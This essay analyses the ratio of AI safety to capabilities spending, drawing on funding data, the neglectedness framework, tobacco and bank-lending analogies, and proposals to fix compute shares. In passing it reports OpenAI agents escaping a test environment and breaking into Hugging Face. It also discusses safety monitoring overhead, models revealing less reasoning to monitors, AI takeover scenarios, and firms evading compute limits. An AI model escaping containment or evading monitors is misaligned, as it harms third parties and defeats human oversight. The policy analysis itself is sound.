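Researchers' pay may be the smaller part of the cost of safety work, because safety researchers also train and run models, and computing is the labs' largest expense. If the five labs devote 2% of their $100 billion of R&D to safety, they spend $2 billion, more than all the funders on Manifund's list combined, and at 10% they spend $10 billion. Anthropic alone could match the list's total by putting about 8% of its current R&D computing into safety. Some researchers want companies to spend a minimum share of R&D on safety, but nobody could enforce such a rule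 without knowing these figures.

A published figure would still need careful reading. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably include that work in its safety budget or leave it out. Philanthropy also pays for some work that companies benefit from directly. For example, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to help investigate, including Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropy.

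### Nine ratios for 2026

The table compares three versions of safety spending with three versions of capabilities spending, all in billions of dollars. The broad version of safety spending adds $250 million for governments and $2 billion for the labs to Manifund's total.

| Safety spending | Four-company capex: 730 | Capex without Amazon's non-cloud spending: 650 | Five labs' R&D computing: 100 |
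|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious philanthropy: 1.22 | 730 ÷ 1.22: 1 to 600 | 650 ÷ 1.22: 1 to 530 | 100 ÷ 1.22: 1 to 82 |
| Philanthropy as listed: 1.85 | 730 ÷ 1.85: 1 to 395 | 650 ÷ 1.85: 1 to 350 | 100 ÷ 1.85: 1 to 54 |
| Broad: 4.1 | 730 ÷ 4.1: 1 to 180 | 650 ÷ 4.1: 1 to 160 | 100 ÷ 4.1: 1 to 24 |

The headline ratio, about 1 to 400, is in the middle row of the first column. Its main merit is that anyone can check it, since both totals come from published figures. But much of the equipment bought with the capex will serve customers rather than train new models.

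The bottom right cell, 1 to 24, is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it compares spending on all safety work with spending on research that makes models more capable. It is also the least reliable of the nine, since two of its main inputs are guesses. If the labs spent 10% of their R&D on safety instead of 2%, the ratio would become 1 to 8, but they would have to spend an implausible amount on safety to bring it close to the energy ratio.

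Which column to use depends on the question. Research budgets are the better measure of how fast labs are learning to build more powerful systems. Capex is a better measure of how many of those systems will be running in a few years and how much computing power labs will have for later experiments. Labs can also switch chips from serving customers to training, so the boundary between the two columns isn't fixed.

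### How estimates get so far apart

The range of 1:200 to 1:1,200 comes from Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, which attributes the spread to whether all of the big technology companies' capex is treated as AI spending and whether corporate safety teams are included. The table's first column runs from 1:180 to 1:600, so it reproduces only the lower half of Globaia's range.

Mixing years can account for the rest. Capex is growing so fast that a writer who divides this year's capex by last year's grants, perhaps because those are the latest figures available, will get a much more lopsided ratio than either year's figures would give. The list below shows how real figures can produce ratios from about 1:100 to more than 1:10,000.

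| Ratio | Safety spending | Capabilities spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | $7.3 billion: philanthropy, governments and $5.2 billion by the labs | 2026 capex of four companies |
| 1 to 400 | $1.85 billion: philanthropy as listed for 2026 | The same |
| 1 to 1,300 | $566 million: philanthropy as listed for 2025 | The same |
| 1 to 2,100 | $351 million: what Coefficient says it committed to AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2025 | The same |
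| 1 to 11,000 | $64 million: the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone in 2026 | The same |

The ratio of 1 to 2,000 that Harris attributed to Russell is close to the fourth row, though Russell may have calculated it differently. Getting a ratio of that size now requires counting only one large funder or using old figures for safety spending. A ratio of 1 to 10,000 for 2026 would imply that the world spends $73 million a year on AI safety, which is less than half of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

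Long-term contracts can also inflate the ratio. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Both cover several years, so comparing Anthropic's commitments with one year of philanthropy would give a nearly meaningless ratio of 1 to 430 for that company alone.

### Whether the ratio is widening

Philanthropic safety spending rose relative to capex between 2025 and 2026, more than tripling while capex grew by roughly 75%. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies' capex was about $250 billion in 2024 and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025, so $420 billion is a reasonable estimate for the year. Giving in 2025 was $566 million, so the ratio was about 1 to 740, compared with 1 to 395 in 2026.

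Part of that tripling may not happen, because the 2025 figure is mostly a record of grants and the 2026 figure is mostly a forecast. With the cautious total of $1.22 billion, the 2026 ratio is 1 to 600, which is still narrower than in 2025. The ratio would widen only if 2026 giving were below about $980 million, little more than half of what Manifund expects. The 2025 total also lacks a figure for Astralis, but adding one would barely change the result, since Astralis gave out just over $30 million in its first 18 months.

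Globaia, by contrast, says the gap is accelerating, which is correct in dollars. The difference between capex and safety giving grew from about $420 billion to about $730 billion. Safety giving tripled, but from such a small base that it added far fewer dollars than capex did by growing three quarters. The ratio seems more useful for judging neglectedness, because the difference would keep growing for years even if safety giving doubled annually.

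Growth in philanthropic giving looks less encouraging when compared with growth in the labs' own spending. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year, according to You's estimate. Giving grew 3.3-fold on Manifund's figures, roughly keeping pace, but only 2.2-fold on the cautious figures, which means it fell behind. It is unknown whether the labs' internal safety budgets grew as quickly as the rest of their research, and changes in those budgets could easily outweigh any change in philanthropy.

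Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion on capex in 2027. To keep the ratio at 1 to 400, philanthropists would have to give much more than they do now, about $2.5 billion.

### AI wealth on both sides

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people and institutions whose wealth depends on AI companies, most clearly the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is one of the four companies in the capex total. Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn also finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund and are the largest named donors to Lightcone Commons. These four funders account for $1.36 billion of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or nearly three quarters. Astralis, by contrast, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

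Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading labs lost around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude estimated the chance of this at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. The estimate is a hunch, but even a 10% chance is a serious risk for organisations that depend on annual grants.

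A crash would probably reduce both capex and safety giving. If each fell by half, the ratio would stay at 1 to 395 while safety researchers lost more than $900 million a year. Data centres already built would keep running, so the ratio could stay the same even though safety work had fallen sharply and AI systems were as powerful as before. However, another of Chen's commenters suggests that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed and the danger would be less urgent.

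For now, donors expect the money to grow. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. According to TNW, his figure closely follows an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, and assumed they would give away 10% a year. She noted that the annual amount could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. A fall in valuations would reduce it.

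Only part of that money would go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research, and Anthropic's $200 million commitment with the Gates Foundation has no obvious connection to safety. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would roughly double. For safety spending to reach a ratio of 1 to 100 against $1 trillion of capex, it would have to be $10 billion a year, about a quarter of all the new giving Berger expects.

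## The case for counting only the money spent on the problem

The standard view among people who use neglectedness to choose causes is that only money spent on solving the problem counts. The reference page *Neglectedness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, takes this view and gives "uncrowdedness" as another name for neglectedness.

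Cotton-Barratt (2016), the Oxford researcher who worked out the formula behind 80,000 Hours' version of the framework, prefers the term "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness". People also call a problem neglected when they mean that it should get more money. He illustrates the difference with two gold deposits, a small one that is easy to dig and a large one that is harder. The first miner should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has priority depends on whether we are placing one miner or planning for the whole workforce.

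Some of the disagreement about spending ratios probably comes from this ambiguity. Someone who calls AI safety neglected because companies spend 400 times as much on building AI may mean that the world should spend far more on safety. That could be true even if the next dollar would achieve very little.

### The formula

Cotton-Barratt splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (percent more resources per extra dollar)

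The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate units cancel, so the equation is true by definition.

Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth $10 billion, and people spend $50 million a year on it. Solving 1% of it would be worth $100 million. If spending 1% more, or $500,000, would solve another 0.02% of the problem, the extra money would do $2 million of good, or $4 per extra dollar.

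The third factor, neglectedness, is one divided by current spending on the problem, so spending on the problem's drivers doesn't affect it. An extra dollar adds one fifty-millionth to a budget of $50 million and one five-billionth to a budget of $5 billion.

Because the equation is true by definition, it can't show that less crowded problems are better. If each million dollars cleaned the same length of river, however much people had already spent, a 1% increase in a budget ten times as large would clean ten times as much river. Solvability would be ten times higher and neglectedness ten times lower, so current spending would make no difference to the value of the next dollar. Low spending counts in a problem's favor only if returns diminish, and how much it counts depends on how fast they diminish.

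### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and the value of the next dollar halves every time spending doubles. If so, solvability is the same at any level of spending, and neglectedness accounts for the whole effect of existing spending on the value of another dollar.

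If returns are logarithmic, the formula underestimates the value of the next dollar by about 30% when it uses 80,000 Hours' doubling of resources instead of a 1% increase. The error is the same for every problem, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

In an essay for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt explains why a whole field might behave this way. A field might have 30 open problems, of which ten would cost about $1 million each to solve, ten about $10 million and ten about $100 million. The first ten would cost $10 million altogether, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. If the expensive problems are no more valuable on average than the cheap ones, each group does the same amount of good as the one before it for ten times the money. The argument holds only if costs are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and no single discovery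 is worth far more than the rest.

Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) cites evidence from drug approvals, the history of research and experience curves, which track how the cost of a product falls as manufacturers make more of it. Experience curves are awkward evidence in the case of clean energy. The fall in solar prices since 2015 looks like increasing returns, but a donor's dollar may do less now than it would have then, because private investors are much more likely to build solar farms without her money.

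AI safety might be one problem, such as keeping control of systems more capable than people, rather than a list of 30 separate ones. Half a solution could then be worth very little. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, shows that a similar three-factor formula can apply to a single problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose the total cost of a solution is equally likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion, between $10 billion and $100 billion, or between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion adds a one-in-three chance of success for $9 billion. The next one-in-three chance costs $90 billion. Although all the benefit comes at a single unknown level of spending, the expected benefit still rises roughly with the logarithm of spending.

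### Driver spending as part of scale

Under this view, spending that worsens a problem can still make it more urgent. If faster AI development raised the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 10%, the problem's scale would double because eliminating the risk would be worth twice as much. Counting that development again under neglectedness would overstate the value of safety work. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as one reason for using precise definitions instead of its informal version of the framework.

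Suppose people spend $10 million a year on cleaning a river, factory owners invest $250 million a year beside it, and pollution does $1 billion of harm. Doubling the clean-up budget would prevent 10% of the harm, so the extra $10 million would do $100 million of good, or $10 per extra dollar. Now suppose factory investment doubles to $500 million and the harm doubles to $2 billion. If doubling the clean-up budget would still prevent 10% of the harm, it would do $200 million of good, or $20 per extra dollar.

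The larger harm accounts for all of that increase. But the spending ratio has also changed from 1:25 to 1:50, and someone who concludes that the river is twice as neglected will double the answer again, to $40, which is twice what the money would achieve.

The example assumes that the clean-up crews can still remove the same share of the pollution. If there were so much more waste that doubling their budget prevented only 5% of the harm, an extra dollar would again do $10 of good. This fall in solvability would cancel out the rise in scale. Driver spending may therefore affect the value of a dollar in ways other than making the problem larger, but the double-counting argument shows that any such effect needs its own evidence, which the spending ratio doesn't provide.

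### Ranking climate change and AI

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) applies this view to both causes. It moved climate change from the top category of problems, where AI remained, to the one that includes global health. It did so partly because annual climate finance had nearly doubled, from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion, according to the research group Climate Policy Initiative. 80,000 Hours argues that, other things being equal, the 100,000th person to work on a problem will probably achieve less than the 100th.

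The discussion of neglectedness covers climate finance, public opinion and emissions laws, but not fossil fuel investment. Fossil fuels instead affect the assessment of scale, through projections of future warming. In 2014, projected warming by 2100 under the policies then in place was about 3.9°C. By 2024, the projection had fallen to about 2.7°C, and 80,000 Hours thought climate change was much less likely than AI to cause human extinction. Its ranking therefore depends on more than neglectedness.

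80,000 Hours also says climate change should get more money, and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has called for three to six times the current amount. This is consistent with the lower ranking, because how much the world should spend in total is a separate question from where one more person should work. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for someone with a much better way of making progress than the usual work, who might reasonably choose climate change even though the field is crowded.

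People have also made cruder comparisons on the Effective Altruism Forum. One compared about $500 billion a year of climate finance with the $140 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had ever given to reduce AI risk, and put the ratio at around 10,000. The ratio of those figures is about 3,600, and it compares a single year of climate finance with several years of grants.

The ratio of clean energy investment to AI safety philanthropy depends on the period counted. It is about 1,200 for 2026 alone, but about 1,800 for 2025 and 2026 together, because safety giving was much lower in 2025. Cotton-Barratt's argument concerns all the resources that people have put into a field, because a research problem stays solved. Annual totals make more sense for work that people have to repeat, such as distributing mosquito nets, but for research they probably make a young, fast-growing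 field look more crowded than it is.

Discounting clean energy spending that has other motives narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An older 80,000 Hours profile, quoted in the forum post *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, put climate spending at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year but counted it as only $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because much of it would have happened anyway. The same tenfold discount would reduce the $2.2 trillion for 2026 to $220 billion, which is still about 120 times what AI safety receives from philanthropy. After a 99% discount, it would still be about 12 times as much. Some AI safety money is presumably wasted too, and discounting that would widen the gap again.

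### Whether current spending predicts the value of the next dollar

The formula is less useful if current spending is a poor guide to what the next dollar would do. It may be a poor guide for several reasons, one of which is that other donors may already be spending their money well. If they all had good information and shared the same values, they would move money to wherever it did the most good until the next dollar did equally well in every field they funded. Some fields would still have much larger budgets than others, but a small budget would no longer indicate a good opportunity.

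80,000 Hours replies that society is far from efficient at doing good. Someone who cares ten times as much about future generations as the average person should expect to have about ten times as much impact, by her own standards, when she works on problems that affect them. Other people will have passed over good opportunities that looked mediocre to them. This is a good reply, but it may have weakened for AI safety as more donors with those values have arrived.

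Investment in clean energy also doesn't necessarily go to the projects that would do the most for the climate per donated dollar, because most investors want a profit and start with the most profitable projects. A campaign for stricter limits on methane leaks earns nobody a return, and it may be just as good an opportunity after investors put another trillion dollars into solar farms. Even a crowded field can contain excellent opportunities. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on research and development, yet Coefficient Giving helped fund protein design research that later won a Nobel Prize.

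Cotton-Barratt's model is a partial answer, because it doesn't depend on funders choosing well. He compares funders who always pick the best remaining problem with funders who know nothing and work on every problem at once. In one example, the uninformed funders face 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total spending rises from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. The match is worse near the end of the list. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value falls by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9, because the list is further from running out.

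So ignorance alone doesn't make the prediction much less accurate. But the model assumes that uninformed funders spread their money over every problem, including the best ones. It doesn't cover investors who leave a whole class of problems unfunded because it is unprofitable. A defender of the standard view can treat that class as a separate problem with its own small budget. That is often sensible, but it means the total for the wider field was the wrong number to use.

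Another criticism is that the formula is redundant, because anyone who knows how much of a problem a doubling of resources would solve, and what the doubling would cost, already has an estimate of what extra money achieves. Donors who can measure results directly, as they can with mosquito nets, don't need to know what the rest of the world spends. Donors can't do this for AI safety, where guessing what doubling the whole field would achieve is very hard, but easier than guessing what another $1,000 would achieve. The formula is most useful for problems like this, although its answers are also hardest to check there.

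The biggest uncertainty in comparing climate change with AI is how fast returns diminish. According to the forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish much more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health. Under that assumption, the value of the next dollar is proportional to current spending raised to the power of −0.375, so doubling spending reduces that value by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

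The post shows that the curve depends on how many mediocre opportunities there are. If a donor who accepts opportunities half as good can spend twice as much in total, returns are logarithmic. On GiveWell's curve, she could spend more than six times as much. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt accepts that there could be a great many opportunities to fund mediocre research, but he still leans towards roughly logarithmic returns for research breakthroughs.

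Suppose climate change received 1,200 times as much remedial spending as AI safety, and the two problems were otherwise alike. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do 1,200 times as much good in AI safety. If returns to both followed GiveWell's curve, it would do about 14 times as much. On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, where two points mean a factor of ten, the 1,200-fold advantage is worth about six points and the 14-fold advantage just over two. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in differences of four points or more, and regards differences of three or less as a close call.

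## The case for weighing that money against what drives the problem

In the river example, doubling factory investment doubled the harm, but doubling the clean-up budget still prevented 10% of it. People who compare remedial spending with driver spending doubt that clean-up crews can usually keep up so easily. A boat that skims a fixed number of tonnes of waste each day will catch a smaller share when more waste arrives, so the crews would fall further behind on the same budget. This argument is about whether the remedy is large enough for the problem, and it doesn't establish how much good one more dollar would do.

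### Safety costs that grow with AI

Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. At that rate, $1 billion of monitoring covers $5 billion of computing. If computing triples to $15 billion, the same budget covers a third of it, and if computing triples again, a ninth. Safety spending stays at $1 billion, but its ratio to computing spending falls from 1:5 to 1:45, the same ninefold drop as in coverage.

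Faster change has a similar effect. Suppose a team needs two months to test a new model properly. If a lab releases three models a year, the team can test them all, but if it releases twelve, the team can test only six.

Some safety work doesn't become more expensive as AI use grows. Inventing a method for detecting deception costs the same whether a lab runs a thousand copies of a model or a million, although using the method costs more with more copies. Philanthropy pays mostly for research, while labs pay for monitoring their own systems, so the argument is stronger for the labs' internal budgets, which are largely secret, than for the $1.85 billion in the headline ratio.

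Safety research can still lose value as AI changes. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI models are showing less of how they arrive at their answers. Researchers who have learned to spot dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning will have less of it to read. In that case, spending on capabilities has made some safety research less useful, even though the safety budget hasn't shrunk.

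OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have endorsed something close to this argument. In 2024 they wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model" (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Anyone who agrees with them can't judge a safety budget by its size alone. But spending is an imperfect measure of the stakes, because a cheap model could be more dangerous than an expensive one.

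Most people who cite the AI ratio leave the argument implicit. Mills notes that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years and that thousands of AI agents are difficult to review, but gives no figure for safety spending. Olson compares safety investment to a rounding error and also leaves readers to work out why the imbalance matters. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an appeal for more government money for alignment, comes closer to stating it. It argues that "AI capabilities spending is 1000x greater than alignment spending" and that this makes it easier to use numbers to argue for more funding than for more regulation, but it doesn't show what the extra money would achieve.

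Commenters in the forum thread *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* disagree about whether to define neglectedness by more than the resources invested in a problem. One would stop calling AI safety neglected once governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it and the world was "at least plausibly on-track" to deal with the problem. Being on track depends on how fast AI is advancing, so no fixed budget could guarantee it. Another commenter replies that neglectedness should mean only the resources invested, and that the chance of success belongs under tractability.

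### Tobacco marketing

In 1998, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. Since then, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups have regularly compared what states spend on preventing smoking with what tobacco companies spend on marketing. In recent years, the figures have been roughly $700 million and $8 billion, a ratio of about 1 to 11.

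The campaigners use the ratio to try to embarrass state governments into spending more, without much success. States still spend less than a quarter of the $3.3 billion a year that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. The agency based that target on what good prevention programmes cost, so even in tobacco control the official goal is a total amount of spending rather than a ratio.

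An earlier advertising rule probably did more. In 1967, the Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements to also air messages against smoking. At the peak, they showed about one health message for every three advertisements, and smoking per adult fell. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Most of the free health messages disappeared too, and smoking per adult rose slightly over the next few years. Other things affect how much people smoke, but the episode suggests that cutting the spending that drives a problem can backfire when the remedy depends on that spending. AI safety faces the same risk because so much of its funding comes from technology fortunes.

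### Banks and fossil fuels

The clearest case for a ratio comes from a campaign about bank lending. In January 2024, Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, and three of the city's pension funds filed shareholder proposals asking six large North American banks to disclose how much financing they provided for clean energy relative to fossil fuels. The banks had promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending, and the funds wanted a way to check. In the NYC Comptroller's January 2024 statement, Lander said banks seemed to believe they could "just scale up financing of clean energy, without phasing out fossil fuel finance". The NYC Comptroller's April 2024 statement argues that a ratio "integrates both halves of the equation".

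JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Royal Bank of Canada agreed to disclose their ratios, and the funds dropped those proposals. A JPMorgan spokesperson told American Banker that the bank would need time and resources to develop a useful approach. Shareholders rejected the proposals at the other three banks. Support was 26% at Bank of America and 29% at Goldman Sachs, according to Utility Dive. A Canadian shareholder group, SHARE, filed its own proposals in 2025. White and Freeman's *Calculating an Energy Supply Banking Ratio* lists the Bank of Nova Scotia among the banks that have since committed to disclosure.

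JPMorgan published its ratio first, in November 2024. Utility Dive's *Banks Improving Clean Energy Finance Ratios, Still Well Short Of Net-Zero Pace* (2025) reports the bank's figure for 2023 as $1.29 of financing for low-carbon energy for each dollar that went to carbon-intensive energy. BloombergNEF puts the bank's ratio at around 0.7 to 1 in every year from 2021 to 2024, so it and JPMorgan disagree about which kind of energy gets more of the bank's financing.

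BloombergNEF puts the ratio of clean to fossil financing for banks worldwide at 0.89 to 1 in 2024, up 0.01 from 2023. Debt issuance rose by about 18% in 2024 for both low-carbon and fossil fuel companies. Campaigners wanted a ratio because a bank with similar figures could truthfully announce a large increase in clean financing without its shareholders learning that its fossil financing had grown just as fast.

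The campaign got a few banks to publish, but there is little sign it changed their lending. It may be too early to tell, since the 2024 figures cover a year that was almost over when JPMorgan first published. BloombergNEF attributes the banks' slow progress partly to long relationships with clients whose businesses change slowly. Several large banks have left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group committed to cutting the emissions its members finance, and some have scaled back their targets.

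The pension funds in this campaign used the ratio to check whether a bank was keeping its own promises, and they had BloombergNEF's 4 to 1 benchmark to compare it with. Nobody in the campaign used it to decide whether climate change deserved money more than some other cause. The funds' use seems much easier to defend than dividing the energy ratio by the AI ratio.

### Fixed shares for AI safety

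In AI, proposals based on the same idea have mostly set a minimum share of a company's own budget. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites their proposal as a forerunner of more recent ones. A third of the five leading labs' estimated $100 billion of research computing would be about $33 billion. If the labs now devote 2% to safety, they would have to spend nearly 17 times as much. The true gap could be smaller because "ethical use" covers more than preventing severe harm, but the labs publish too little for outsiders to tell.

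In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI's managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious projects. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people. Tech Brew's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation puts the team's actual share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

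The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by July 2026. The pledge was closer to a fixed amount than to the fixed share it sounded like, so it would have shrunk relative to OpenAI's other work even if the company had kept it.

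OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement did say that many teams would contribute. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge's literal terms. But the team that the pledge helped to recruit no longer exists, and outsiders have no figures with which to check the company's claim.

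By August 2026, OpenAI was spending heavily on at least one area of safety, the monitoring system with 20% overhead. It had also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to tests in which OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The break-in and the test results seem to have influenced OpenAI more than the pledge did.

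That month, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed making such shares compulsory. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require each leading company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group would phase in the safety requirement, starting at around 5%, a level low enough to be tolerable even if companies diverted all of it to capabilities research.

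In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea for the same group in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to publish regular, audited accounts of how they use their computing power and then move much of it away from capabilities research. The table shows their illustrative company before and after the change.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
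| Customer work that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the first two rows count as capabilities and the third as safety, the safety-to-capabilities ratio rises from about 1:16 to about 1:2. Safety research nearly triples, while capabilities work falls by more than two thirds. The cut in capabilities work therefore accounts for slightly more of the improvement than the growth in safety research.

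Energy modellers derived the 4 to 1 benchmark from scenarios, but AI has no equivalent scenarios, so the proposed shares for safety rest on much looser reasoning. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The requirement would apply once models scored 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and would rise after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The nuclear comparison is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but reactor designers know much more about making a reactor safe than AI researchers know about controlling a system smarter than they are.

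The AI Futures Project itself regards compute shares as second best. It would rather limit risk directly, for example by having independent assessors check that a company's work carries less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A fixed share slows AI most at relatively low levels of capability, whereas the group most wants extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. But assessors might be wrong or give in to pressure from companies or the government, and computing power is easier to measure than risk.

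### Relabelling the work

A company could meet a minimum safety share by relabeling work it already does, which is a serious problem. Most AI research probably affects both safety and capabilities, so a company would have plenty of borderline projects to reclassify. The two figures for JPMorgan show how much definitions can matter even without intent to mislead.

However, relabelling distorts a simple total of safety spending nearly as much as it distorts the ratio. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research and calls $200 million of it safety. If it relabels another $1 billion as safety, its apparent safety spending rises sixfold, and the ratio of safety to other research rises nearly sevenfold, from 1:49 to about 1:7.

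The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is a requirement that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety allocation. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would then be helping its competitors at its own expense, so it would have little reason to cheat. But companies might also keep their best models and code out of safety experiments for fear of revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that revealed how a model was built, though each exception would make cheating a little easier.

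A stricter definition of capabilities work would also help. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. A longer version of the reallocation proposal, credited to Dean and Larsen, counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every job they ran and publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% of its computing power for capabilities could be using 21%.

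Companies might also move forbidden work to computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research this way, including limits that don't mention computing power. If he is right, regulators would need audited accounts of computing use whatever rule they chose. Those accounts would also replace much of the guesswork in current estimates of the AI ratio.

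### Cutting the driver

A ratio can also improve when spending on the solution doesn't grow. In 2023, bank financing for low-carbon energy fell by 1.4%, but financing for fossil fuels fell by 18%, to $870 billion. BloombergNEF's *The Magic Number Is 4-to-1* gives a ratio of 0.73 to 1 for 2022, and it rose to nearly 0.9 to 1 in 2023. This is odd if the ratio is meant to measure effort on the problem, because banks put slightly less money into low-carbon energy.

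Supporters of the ratio think the banks deserved a better score, at least if the fall in fossil financing was real. New solar farms help the climate only to the extent that people burn less coal, oil and gas as a result. The French bank BNP Paribas raised its ratio from below 1.4 in 2021 to more than 2, mainly by shrinking its fossil fuel business. Lander wanted other banks to do the same.

In AI, cutting capabilities research would give safety researchers more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping it at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to set up stronger controls. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to shift resources towards safety or wider use of AI if automated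 AI research crosses a danger threshold. For anyone who thinks capabilities research is the source of the danger, a measure that ignored such a shift would miss half of the available remedies.

People who count only remedial spending would avoid double counting by crediting such a cut once, as a fall in the scale of the problem. The advantage of the ratio is that people can use one published figure to hold a company to account for both halves of its budget, which is hard to do with separate estimates of scale and tractability.

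Cutting the money that drives a problem helps only if nobody else replaces it. Banks reduced fossil financing by 18% in 2023, but companies' investment in fossil fuels did not fall by nearly as much. Total investment in energy supply rose from $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion, mostly because low-carbon investment grew. Oil companies that lose one lender can borrow from another or spend their own profits.

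An AI lab that slowed down alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals in the same way. The AI Futures Project would therefore apply its minimum shares to every leading American company at once. These minimums would not cover China, which the group estimates would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The group expects a domestic slowdown to gain about a year, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades.

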